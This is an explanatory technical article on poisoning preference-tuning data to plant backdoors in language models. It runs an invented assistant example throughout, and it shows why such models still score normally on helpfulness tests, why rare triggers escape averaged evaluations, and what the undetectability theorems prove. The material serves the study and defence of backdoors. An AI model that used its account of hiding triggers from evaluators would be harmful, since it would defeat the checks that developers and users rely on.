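# Why a backdoored preference-tuned language model can pass ordinary helpfulness tests

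## Preference tuning, backdoors and the check on ordinary performance

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Paid annotators, users of a product or other language models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind, often without being able to trace where each comparison came from. Someone who corrupts part of this data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the prompt.

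Researchers who study such backdoors also measure how well the corrupted model does ordinary work. It usually scores close to a clean model, meaning one trained the same way on unpoisoned data. Interpreting these scores requires knowing how preference tuning works, what the attacker wants from it, and what each study measures as "utility".

Tern is an invented general assistant that its developer tunes on 100,000 preference pairs. An attacker has altered 3,000 of them so that, whenever the prompt contains a secret word, Tern ignores the question and urges the user to buy something new from a particular shop. Without the word, Tern answers like any other assistant.

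### From preference pairs to a tuned model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model trained on internet text, into an assistant called InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that the contractor preferred, and the answer $y_l$ that the contractor ranked lower.

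The pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The usual link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores counts. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training then minimises the loss

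$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. The loss is high wherever the reward model scores the losing answer above the winning one. It takes the labels as given, so a corrupted pair pulls on the reward model just as an honest pair does. Suppose that a user asks Tern how to get limescale out of a kettle. In the honest pairs, instructions with vinegar beat a sales pitch. In the altered pairs the prompt contains the secret word and the pitch wins. A reward model can satisfy both sets at once by scoring the pitch low without the word and high with it.

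In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards high scores. The objective has a brake built in:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervised model from which it started. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities for answers differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could shift toward answers that the reward model cannot score accurately, or collapse into repeating a few high-scoring ones. This step uses no human labels, so a corrupted label can affect the tuned model only through the reward model, which may weaken its effect.

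Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes a shorter road. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best tuned model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

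Bradley-Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss has the same form as $L_R$, with the language model's own probabilities in place of a reward score. DPO thus replaces the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning with ordinary training on a fixed set of pairs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that an attacker can corrupt such a set either by flipping labels on existing pairs or by adding new ones. DPO trains the language model directly on these pairs.

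### Backdoors and the attacker's two aims

Backdoors predate chat assistants. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied image classifiers that a customer pays someone else to train. One of their classifiers read street signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. They called the secret property of the input, here the sticker, the backdoor trigger. In their scenario, the customer tests the delivered model on labelled images kept back from the trainer and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a set target.

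Because of that test, the model must behave as the attacker wishes when the trigger is present and do well on everything else, or the customer will reject it. Gu and colleagues contrasted this with an earlier attack that corrupted 10% of the training data and made a classifier mislabel one class 99% of the time. Any customer with a validation set would probably notice that. The backdoored street-sign classifier that Gu and colleagues built lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images.

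Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, applied the same two aims to preference tuning. Their attacker is an annotator who wants a safety-trained model to obey harmful requests when the trigger is present and to stay safe otherwise, so that nobody looks for the backdoor. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave another reason for the model to behave normally without the trigger. Their attacker builds and distributes the model, and people will only adopt a model that works well. They therefore list "utility" among the attacker's objectives, alongside effectiveness and two others that concern attempts to remove the backdoor.

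Clean utility, meaning how well a model does ordinary tasks on prompts without the trigger, is therefore one measure of an attack's success. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists accuracy on clean data among the main metrics for judging an attack, with higher values counting in the attack's favour. When a study reports that its poisoned model kept its utility, this shows that the attacker met the second aim and is not evidence that the model is healthy.

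The attack success rate measures the first aim. It is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If testers put the secret word into 500 prompts and Tern delivers its sales pitch on 410 of them, the rate is 82%. This rate needs a baseline, because a clean model may show the same behaviour by chance. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), where the poison enters much earlier than preference tuning, the clean models scored 0.0% on every test of attack success. The poisoned models almost never produced the planted output on clean prompts, and never did so after later training. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for poisoned preference data, tests backdoors that make a model mention a well-known brand or politician. Any model does that occasionally, so the benchmark subtracts the clean model's frequency.

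The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added, which for Tern is 3%. The rate depends on which data is included in the total. Rando and Tramèr's highest rate, 10%, meant 4,253 altered conversations in a harmlessness dataset collected by Anthropic. Anthropic had also collected a helpfulness dataset of about the same size, and the same conversations would be roughly 5% of the two combined.

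### Three quantities that studies call utility

The measure closest to the corrupted data is the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which is the share of pairs kept out of training in which it scores the preferred answer higher. This figure is unlikely to be near 100%, because people disagree about answers. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the contractors who had trained them, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors. A figure in the low seventies can therefore be normal. In Tern's case, testers show the reward model the kettle question with two answers, the vinegar instructions and the sales pitch. It scores the instructions higher on the clean prompt, which counts as correct, but scores the pitch higher when the secret word is added.

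This measure does not directly test the answers that users receive. DPO has no separate reward model to test, but one can still calculate from the tuned model's probabilities which of two answers it ranks higher. A model can rank one kind of answer higher and still write another. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs with 10% poisoned pairs on one Pythia model and one Qwen model. The share of cases in which the model had taken on the poisoned preference rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. Yet the attack success rate on new triggered prompts reached only 30% for Pythia and 7% for Qwen. Qwen's helpfulness score on clean data rose by 18.3 percentage points, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the training was going well.

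In a second group of studies, a person, a language model or a clean reward model reads the tuned model's answers and either rates them or compares them with reference answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tuned model wins. When Tern is asked the kettle question without the secret word, it explains the vinegar and wins about as often as a clean model would. With the word, it delivers the pitch and loses to almost any reference answer. Win rates also depend heavily on the reference answers. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of comparisons against plain GPT-3, but 71% when GPT-3 had some worked examples in its prompt. A poisoned model's win rate therefore means little without a clean model's win rate against the same reference answers and with the same judge.

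General ability benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Das and colleagues use MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, as their only measure of utility. Tern might be asked which of four acids dissolves limescale. It picks the right letter on the clean prompt, and may well do so when the prompt contains the secret word, because a one-letter answer leaves no room for a sales pitch. A benchmark can therefore miss a backdoor even when the trigger is present.

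Benchmark scores and judged quality also diverge in models that nobody has attacked. Ouyang and colleagues found that preference tuning made people like the answers more but lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drop they called an "alignment tax". They also found that classification and question answering, which make up much of such tests, accounted for only about 18% of customers' requests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) saw benchmark scores drop after tuning in their small models and hold or rise in their large ones. Because tuning alone can move the score in either direction, a poisoned model has to be compared with a clean model that went through the same tuning. A comparison with the untuned model would mix the effects of poisoning with those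 of tuning.

Studies use different names for these quantities. *DPOison-VL* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, reports "clean accuracy" and "general utility" separately, alongside attack success, and measures general utility with two public sets of questions about pictures. Other studies use clean accuracy as the measure of utility.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

"Ordinary performance" can also mean two different things: helpfulness, which is how far an answer does what the user needs, and harmlessness, which is how far it avoids causing or assisting harm. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, collected separate data for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with everyday tasks and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which the team then treated as the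 less preferred one.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, since a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Reward models that had learned mainly one of them did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model for harmlessness therefore can't be used to judge helpfulness, and many studies of backdoors report only one of the two. When the secret word is in the prompt, Tern answers with a sales pitch for a kettle. A judge of harmlessness could pass this answer because it hurts nobody, but a judge of helpfulness would mark it down.

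After supervised fine-tuning, Rando and Tramèr used only the harmlessness data in nearly all their experiments, and they checked the tuned models by scoring answers to 224 test prompts for harm. On prompts without the trigger, the average score held steady as the poisoning rate rose. This supports the claim that the models stayed safe without the trigger, but it doesn't show whether they stayed useful. In the published sample answers, both models with 10% poisoning replied to objectionable requests without the trigger with only three dots. The unpoisoned models also gave short replies (one stock reply was "Sorry, what?"), so the dots are weak evidence that poisoning damaged the models, but they do show that an answer can count as harmless with almost no content.

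## Why an average over ordinary prompts misses a rare trigger

Testers calculate reward-model accuracy, win rates and benchmark scores by running a model on many prompts, scoring each result and taking the mean. If a backdoor changes only the results on triggered prompts, its effect on the mean depends on how many of the test prompts contain the trigger.

### The arithmetic of a rare trigger

Let $q$ be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, $C$ the poisoned model's score on clean prompts and $T$ its score on triggered prompts. The overall score is

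$$S = (1-q)\,C + q\,T = C - q\,(C-T)$$

If a fraction $q$ of test prompts contain the trigger, the backdoor lowers overall accuracy by $q(C-T)$ points, where $C$ is the accuracy on clean prompts and $T$ is the accuracy on triggered ones. One of the poisoned reward models that Rando and Tramèr trained was 74.4% accurate on clean prompts and 28.2% accurate on triggered ones, a gap of 46.2 points. If one test prompt in a hundred contained the trigger, the model's overall accuracy would be 73.94%, which is 0.46 points below its accuracy on clean prompts.

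A test of ordinary size cannot detect a loss of only 0.46 points. An accuracy $S$ measured on $n$ items has a 95% margin of error of about $1.96\sqrt{S(1-S)/n}$. For 2,200 items and an accuracy near 74%, the margin is 1.8 points, about four times the loss. The trigger would have to appear in about 4% of the prompts before the loss matched the margin. Testers would need about 34,000 items to reduce the margin to the size of the loss. Giving both models the same items makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because an unusually hard set of questions then affects both, but it does not remove the differences between one training run and the next.

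One prompt in a hundred is also a high estimate, since an attacker who wants to stay hidden will avoid a trigger that users often type by accident. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million ($q = 10^{-6}$), the chance that a test of $n$ prompts contains it at least once is $1-(1-q)^n$. For the 14,042 items in the MMLU test set, that is about 1.4%, so $T$ most likely plays no part in the score. Even if the model got one triggered question wrong, the score would fall by only 0.007 percentage points. Testers would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

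Changing the metric does not help. If each answer scores between 0 and 1, and the poisoned model behaves exactly like a clean one on prompts without the trigger, their average scores differ by at most $q$, the share of test prompts that contain the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) formally defines undetectability for testers who see only averages of a model's results over ordinary data. A backdoor is undetectable to them, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if no average they can request differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between backdoored and honestly trained models. A backdoor that does not change behavior on prompts without the trigger meets this definition with $\varepsilon = q$.

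### Why training can satisfy both aims

So far the argument has assumed that $C$ stays close to a clean model's score. The training loss gives some reason to expect this. With a poisoning rate of $p$, the loss is a weighted sum of two parts:

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}} + p\,L_{\text{triggered}}$$

The first part depends only on how the model scores answers to clean prompts, and the second only on how it scores answers to triggered ones. In a very simple reward model for Tern, the vinegar instructions could outscore the sales pitch by $m + b\,t$, where $t$ is 1 if the secret word is in the prompt and 0 otherwise. In the honest pairs $t$ is 0, so $b$ has no effect on their loss. Training can set $m$ to 3, which gives the instructions a 95% chance of winning on a clean prompt, and $b$ to −6, which gives the pitch the same chance on a triggered one.

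Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a version of this for models that sort inputs into two classes. They describe the result as "learning two classifiers in one", where one classifier is correct on ordinary inputs and the attacker chooses the other. Whether a learner can do this depends on what they call memorization capacity, the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that it could label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly. A linear model has this spare capacity when its inputs have more dimensions than the ordinary data use. The attack then needs enough poisoned examples, but these may be a vanishingly small share of the training set.

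Some models lack the capacity to learn a backdoor alongside the clean task. Manoj and Blum give the example of a linear model with a limit on the size of its weights and a trigger that moves an input by no more than the margin between the two classes. If enough of the training data is poisoned, the model can't fit both the clean and the poisoned examples, so its training error stays above zero, which a developer could notice. A large language model has far more capacity, and a distinctive trigger word is easy to learn. But the proofs don't cover language models, because they assume that some model in the class fits the clean data perfectly, while people's preferences are noisy, and a language model uses the same weights for clean and triggered prompts. The theory therefore suggests that the clean and poisoned parts of the loss will hardly compete, but only measurements on clean prompts can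 confirm this.

Poisoning may not produce a working backdoor if the model cannot tell triggered prompts from clean ones. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a fixed reply whenever a list of numbers satisfied a secret rule. With a rule that was easy to learn, the models gave the reply on 81% to 92% of new lists that satisfied it and on 4% to 9% of those that did not. With a rule chosen to be practically unlearnable, they still separated most of their training examples correctly, but on new lists they gave the reply about equally often whether the rule held or not (30% in both cases for one model). This was supervised fine-tuning on an artificial task, but it shows that a model can memorise poisoned examples without acquiring a working backdoor.

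### What unrecognised poison does to preferences

In preference data, altered pairs whose trigger the model cannot recognise act as wrong labels. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $s$, and that someone flips a random share $p$ of the labels. A now wins in two ways: it won honestly and the label survived, or it lost and the label was flipped. The new probability is

$$s' = s(1-p) + (1-s)\,p = s + p\,(1-2s)$$

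Subtracting one half from both sides shows what has happened:

$$s' - \tfrac12 = (1-2p)\left(s - \tfrac12\right)$$

The flips shrink every preference probability's distance from one half by the same factor. As long as $p$ is below one half, the factor is positive and the better answer is still more likely to be preferred. With $s = 0.8$ and $p = 0.05$, the probability of preferring the better answer falls from 0.8 to 0.77. In the Bradley-Terry model, its reward lead falls from 1.39 to 1.21. A reward model that learned these probabilities exactly would lose no accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

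The tuned model's answers barely change either. The exact solution behind DPO multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If both answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the better one ends up about a million times as likely as the other without the flips and about 177,000 times as likely with them, so in practice users would see the better answer either way.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, derived the same formula for DPO. They also cite studies that found 20% to 40% of the labels in unattacked preference data were wrong or ambiguous. A small amount of poison adds little to this noise. If ordinary noise already flips 25% of the labels, a true preference of 80% appears in the data as 65%, and an attacker who flips another 3% at random lowers it to 64.1%. Rando and Tramèr suspect that this tolerance of noisy labels also makes reinforcement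 learning from human feedback harder to poison.

The derivation assumes unlimited data, a model that fits the resulting probabilities exactly, and random flips. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. Liang and colleagues conclude from the formula that DPO is "not noise-tolerant", because the learned probabilities move further from the true ones as the flip rate rises. They add that DPO gives more weight to pairs whose label contradicts the model's current ranking, as wrong labels often do. They cite earlier work in which a 10% increase in noise could cut DPO's win rate by 30%. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a much smaller effect on a planning task, where DPO's win rate against a fixed competitor was 83.0% with 10% of the labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%. The order of two answers may survive in theory,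 but how much quality a real model loses depends on the task and the data.

An attacker also has no reason to flip labels at random. As Yang and colleagues show, one who chooses which labels to flip can steer a model towards a particular target. Even a simple bias in the direction of the flips can reverse a close preference. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the formula for two unequal flip rates:

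$$s' = (1-p_0)\,s + p_1\,(1-s)$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of A's wins that become losses, and $p_1$ is the share of A's losses that become wins. If people prefer A 52% of the time and the attacker flips a tenth of A's wins but none of its losses, A's share drops to 46.8% and B takes the lead. If the two rates were equal and below one half, A would keep its lead.

Tern's altered pairs are biased in this way because they all favour the sales pitch. Probably few of the honest pairs contain a sales pitch. Suppose that only 2,000 do, and that the pitch loses in every one. The 3,000 altered pairs are then 60% of all the comparisons that involve a pitch, though they are only 3% of the whole dataset. If Tern's reward model couldn't recognise the secret word, it would learn to prefer pitches on every prompt, and an ordinary helpfulness test would expose the problem. This particular attack doesn't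 show up in the average because the reward model can recognise the trigger.

### What a pass adds to the evidence

A developer who has run a helpfulness test wants to know how likely it is that the model is poisoned, given that it passed. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{clean})}$$

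The test affects the odds only through the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. If poisoned and clean models pass about equally often, this ratio is close to one, and a pass barely changes the odds.

The following numbers are invented. Before any testing, Tern's developer puts the probability of poisoning at 1%. Clean models pass the helpfulness test 95% of the time and fail the rest because training sometimes goes wrong for ordinary reasons. Poisoned models pass it 93% of the time.

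| Test (invented figures) | Poisoned models that pass | Clean models that pass | Probability of poisoning after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One helpfulness test | 93% | 95% | 0.98% |
| Ten independent helpfulness tests, all passed | 48% | 60% | 0.81% |
| One helpfulness test, when the attacker releases only models that pass it | 100% | 95% | 1.05% |
| A test that exposes four backdoors in five | 20% | 95% | 0.21% |

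Passing the helpfulness test lowers the probability that the model is backdoored from 1% to 0.98%. A failure would raise it only to 1.4%, because most models that fail are clean ones with some other fault. Passing ten tests would lower it to 0.81% if the results were independent, but scores on benchmarks of general ability tend to rise and fall together, so the real reduction would be smaller.

The third row describes an attacker who trains the model and can run the public benchmarks before releasing it. The attacker Das and colleagues describe could do this. Such an attacker can discard every version that scores badly, so a pass makes poisoning very slightly more likely. An annotator who corrupts preference pairs doesn't have this control over the finished model. A pass justifies much more confidence only in the last row, because poisoned models usually fail that test.

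### What the undetectability theorems prove

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether any efficient test, not just an average over ordinary prompts, could reveal a backdoor. In their setting, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the model approves it. They count the backdoor as undetectable if no test that runs in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

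The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers black-box access, where a tester can submit inputs and read the outputs but cannot look inside the model. It holds for any training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof adds to the model a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so no efficient search finds even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs. The backdoored model is therefore practically as accurate as the original.

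The second theorem covers white-box access, where the bank sees every weight and all the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

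Neither theorem covers a language model tuned on poisoned preferences. The theorems assume an attacker who builds the model or supplies its random numbers, but an annotator contributes only preference pairs. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their white-box standard, because statistical methods for finding traces of poison already existed. A secret word is also far easier to guess than a digital signature. If Tern's trigger is one word from a dictionary of 200,000, a tester can try every word.

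The white-box theorem also does not directly apply to modern language models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, so testers know what a clean network looks like. No one can write down such a distribution for the weights of a pre-trained model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) found that parts of the construction are harder to realise in practice than the theory suggests.

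Later work extends the theorems under further assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks with many layers and rules out detection, up to a small error, even by a tester with unlimited computing power. The networks must begin with a random layer that training never changes, and the backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is not what a preference attacker wants.

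*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) includes a backdoor construction for language models. The paper's main construction assumes that developers routinely obfuscate their networks, rewriting them so that they behave as before but nobody can understand how they work inside. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

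Kaneko considered backdoors planted through poisoned data, explicitly including poisoned preference pairs. He argued that a training procedure that plants a backdoor through labels must learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from the rest. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule. This means data poisoning cannot give an attacker the lasting advantage that a cryptographic key gives its owner.

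This result, however, concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko separates from detecting that a backdoor exists. To reconstruct the rule, a defender needs inputs already marked as triggered or not, and someone who tests with ordinary prompts has no triggered ones. If the trigger occurs once in a million prompts, collecting 10,000 triggered examples by chance would take about ten billion prompts. So no theorem either rules out or guarantees detection for preference-tuned models.

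### When an average does move

The mixture formula also shows when ordinary tests can pick up poisoning. Let $D_c$ be the number of points by which a poisoned model falls short of a clean one on clean prompts, and $D_t$ the shortfall on triggered prompts. The difference between their overall scores is

$$(1-q)\,D_c + q\,D_t$$

The average moves if $q$ is large or if $D_c$ is not close to zero.

A common trigger makes $q$ large. If the trigger were a broad topic that came up in a fifth of the test prompts, the reward model from the first example would lose 9.2 points, about five times the margin of error. The drop depends on how often the trigger appears in the test, which may be quite different from how often users type it. A backdoor that responds to questions about household appliances could affect Tern's users every day and still not change its score on a benchmark of law and chemistry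 questions.

Leakage occurs when the planted behaviour also appears on clean prompts, and it makes $D_c$ larger. The PoisonBench benchmark measures it directly. If the reward model did as badly on 5% of clean prompts as it does on triggered ones, its clean accuracy would fall by 2.3 points, which is more than the margin of error on 2,200 items. Triggers that are hard to recognise are the most likely to leak. When Kaneko fine-tuned models with three published attacks whose triggers were less distinct than a single word, the planted reply appeared on 9% to 18% of inputs without the trigger.

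A high poisoning rate can increase $D_c$ even without leakage, because altered pairs replace unaltered ones and leave less to learn from. If the model doesn't recognise the trigger, the flips also weaken the remaining signal. At a flip rate of 40%, a better answer that is truly preferred 80% of the time appears preferred in only 56% of comparisons. That is still a majority on average, but in a sample of 100 comparisons the better answer would lose its majority by chance about one time in ten. At a flip rate of 5%, this would almost never happen.

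## Accuracy of poisoned reward models on held-out preferences

In theory, a reward model can learn a backdoor and lose almost no accuracy on clean prompts. Researchers can test this most directly on the reward model alone, because they can have it score the same two answers with and without the trigger in the prompt and change nothing else.

### The same pairs with and without the trigger

Rando and Tramèr built their reward models on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Meta's family of open language models, and trained them on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. For each size, they trained one model on unaltered data and six on data poisoned at rates from 0.5% (212 conversations) to 10%.

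Each reward model scored the same 2,200 or so held-out pairs twice, once in their original form and once with the trigger added to every prompt. A ranking counts as correct if the less harmful answer gets the higher score, with or without the trigger, so a working backdoor shows up as low accuracy on triggered prompts.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, clean prompts | 7B, triggered prompts | 13B, clean prompts | 13B, triggered prompts |
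|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The trigger word has almost no effect on the accuracy of unpoisoned models. With 212 altered conversations in the training data, accuracy on triggered prompts is about 31 points lower for both model sizes. At a 10% poisoning rate, the trigger reverses nearly all of the model's rankings. The 7B model is right on 74.1% of clean prompts, and its accuracy on triggered prompts is 27.2%, close to the 25.9% it would score if the trigger reversed every ranking.

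*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measured how often the trigger reversed the rankings of the 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr had released with 10% poisoning. Without the trigger, the model ranked 73.9% of 2,312 harmlessness pairs correctly. Adding the trigger reversed 92.5% of those correct rankings. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that people often get wrong, it reversed 96.9% of the correct rankings. The model's preference data covered only harmlessness, so the backdoor also affected a kind of judgement that the attacker had not poisoned.

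On clean prompts, all six poisoned 7B models in the table were more accurate than the unpoisoned one. Rando and Tramèr also tried two other ways of choosing which conversations to alter, and the 11 resulting 7B models were more accurate than the unpoisoned one too. This is weak evidence that poisoning improves a reward model, because all 17 comparisons use the same unpoisoned training run. If that run turned out slightly worse than usual, every comparison would be skewed in favor of the poisoned models. Among the 13B models, the unpoisoned one was more accurate than five of the six poisoned ones. None of these differences exceeds the margin of error, which is about 1.8 points for a test of this size. Six other triggers gave similar results. Model size affected accuracy more than poisoning did, and the 13B model with 10% poisoning was more accurate on clean prompts than the unpoisoned 7B model.

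### What score margins add

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Suppose the prompt contains the secret word, and one version of Tern's reward model scores the sales pitch 0.1 points above the vinegar instructions while another scores it three points above. Each counts as one error. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the instructions would have a 47.5% chance of winning with the first version but only about a 5% chance with the second. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so a three-point lead pushes the language model much more strongly towards the pitch.

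For every test pair, Rando and Tramèr subtracted the score of the more harmful answer from the score of the less harmful one, then plotted this margin with the trigger against the margin without it. For unpoisoned models, the two margins rise together because the trigger has no effect. As the poisoning rate increases, the relation turns negative, so the pairs that the model ranked correctly by the largest margins on clean prompts are the ones where it most strongly favors the more harmful answer when the trigger is present.

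The plots help explain why the backdoor reached the tuned language models only at a poisoning rate of about 5%, even though triggered accuracy had already collapsed at 0.5%. Rando and Tramèr point out that more poison makes the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings and also puts more triggered prompts into the reinforcement learning stage, and both should help the backdoor reach the language model. They normalised the margins before plotting them, so the plots show how the margins of different pairs compare, but not their size in reward points. Making such a plot also requires knowing the secret trigger word. Without it, a developer can calculate margins only on clean prompts.

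### Poison without a trigger word

An attacker can also corrupt a reward model without putting anything unusual in the prompts. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants a language model to mention a particular name as often as possible, either favourably or unfavourably. The attacker adds preference pairs, most of which favour an answer that names the target in the desired light. Without an artificial trigger, nothing hides the behaviour from ordinary users.

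Baumgärtner and colleagues trained 24 poisoned reward models, one for each combination of six targets (among them Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees), a positive or negative slant, and two datasets. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 44,000 training pairs, and 3,500 to Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which has about 349,000 pairs derived from votes on Reddit answers. All the models were based on a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5.

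Each reward model was tested on ordinary held-out pairs and on special pairs. Each special pair consists of an originally preferred answer and a version of it rewritten to name the target. The figures for the poisoned models are averages over targets and slants.

| Test | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward models |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, accuracy on ordinary pairs | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| HH-RLHF, rewritten answer scores higher than the original | 22.2% | 87.8% |
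| SHP, accuracy on ordinary pairs | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| SHP, rewritten answer scores higher than the original | 64.7% | 89.8% |

Each poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary pairs was close to these averages, ranging from 71.0% to 72.8% on HH-RLHF and from 71.6% to 73.0% on SHP. Under a more extreme version of the attack on HH-RLHF, the reward models ranked the rewritten answer first in 99.6% of cases, but their accuracy on ordinary pairs still averaged 71.1%.

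Rando and Tramèr's test missed the backdoor because the clean prompts lacked the trigger. In this attack, the prompts are the same ones that users would type, but few answers in the ordinary test are likely to mention the target, Pfizer. The test therefore rarely covers the judgement that the attacker has corrupted. In the formula for the overall score, $q$ becomes the share of test pairs in which an answer names the target.

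The size of the effect depends on the baseline. The clean reward model for SHP already put the rewritten answer first in 64.7% of cases, so poisoning added only 25 points, compared with 66 on HH-RLHF. Length may also contribute, because always choosing the longer answer would pick the rewritten one 76.8% of the time on HH-RLHF. But when Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target with a similar name, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola, the share of cases in which the rewritten answer won fell from 87.8% to 63.8% on HH-RLHF and from 89.8% to 75.4% on SHP. The target's name therefore matters, although the poisoned models often favoured related names too. A tester who tried a few brands might find the fault without knowing the target.

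The team tuned the language model with best-of-N sampling, a simpler method than the reinforcement learning in InstructGPT. The language model generates 32 answers to each prompt, then trains on the one the reward model scores highest. If one answer in ten names the target, about 97% of these sets contain at least one that does, so a corrupted reward model nearly always has one to select. The supervised fine-tuning data also contained poisoned answers, which helped the language model produce answers naming the target before this stage began.

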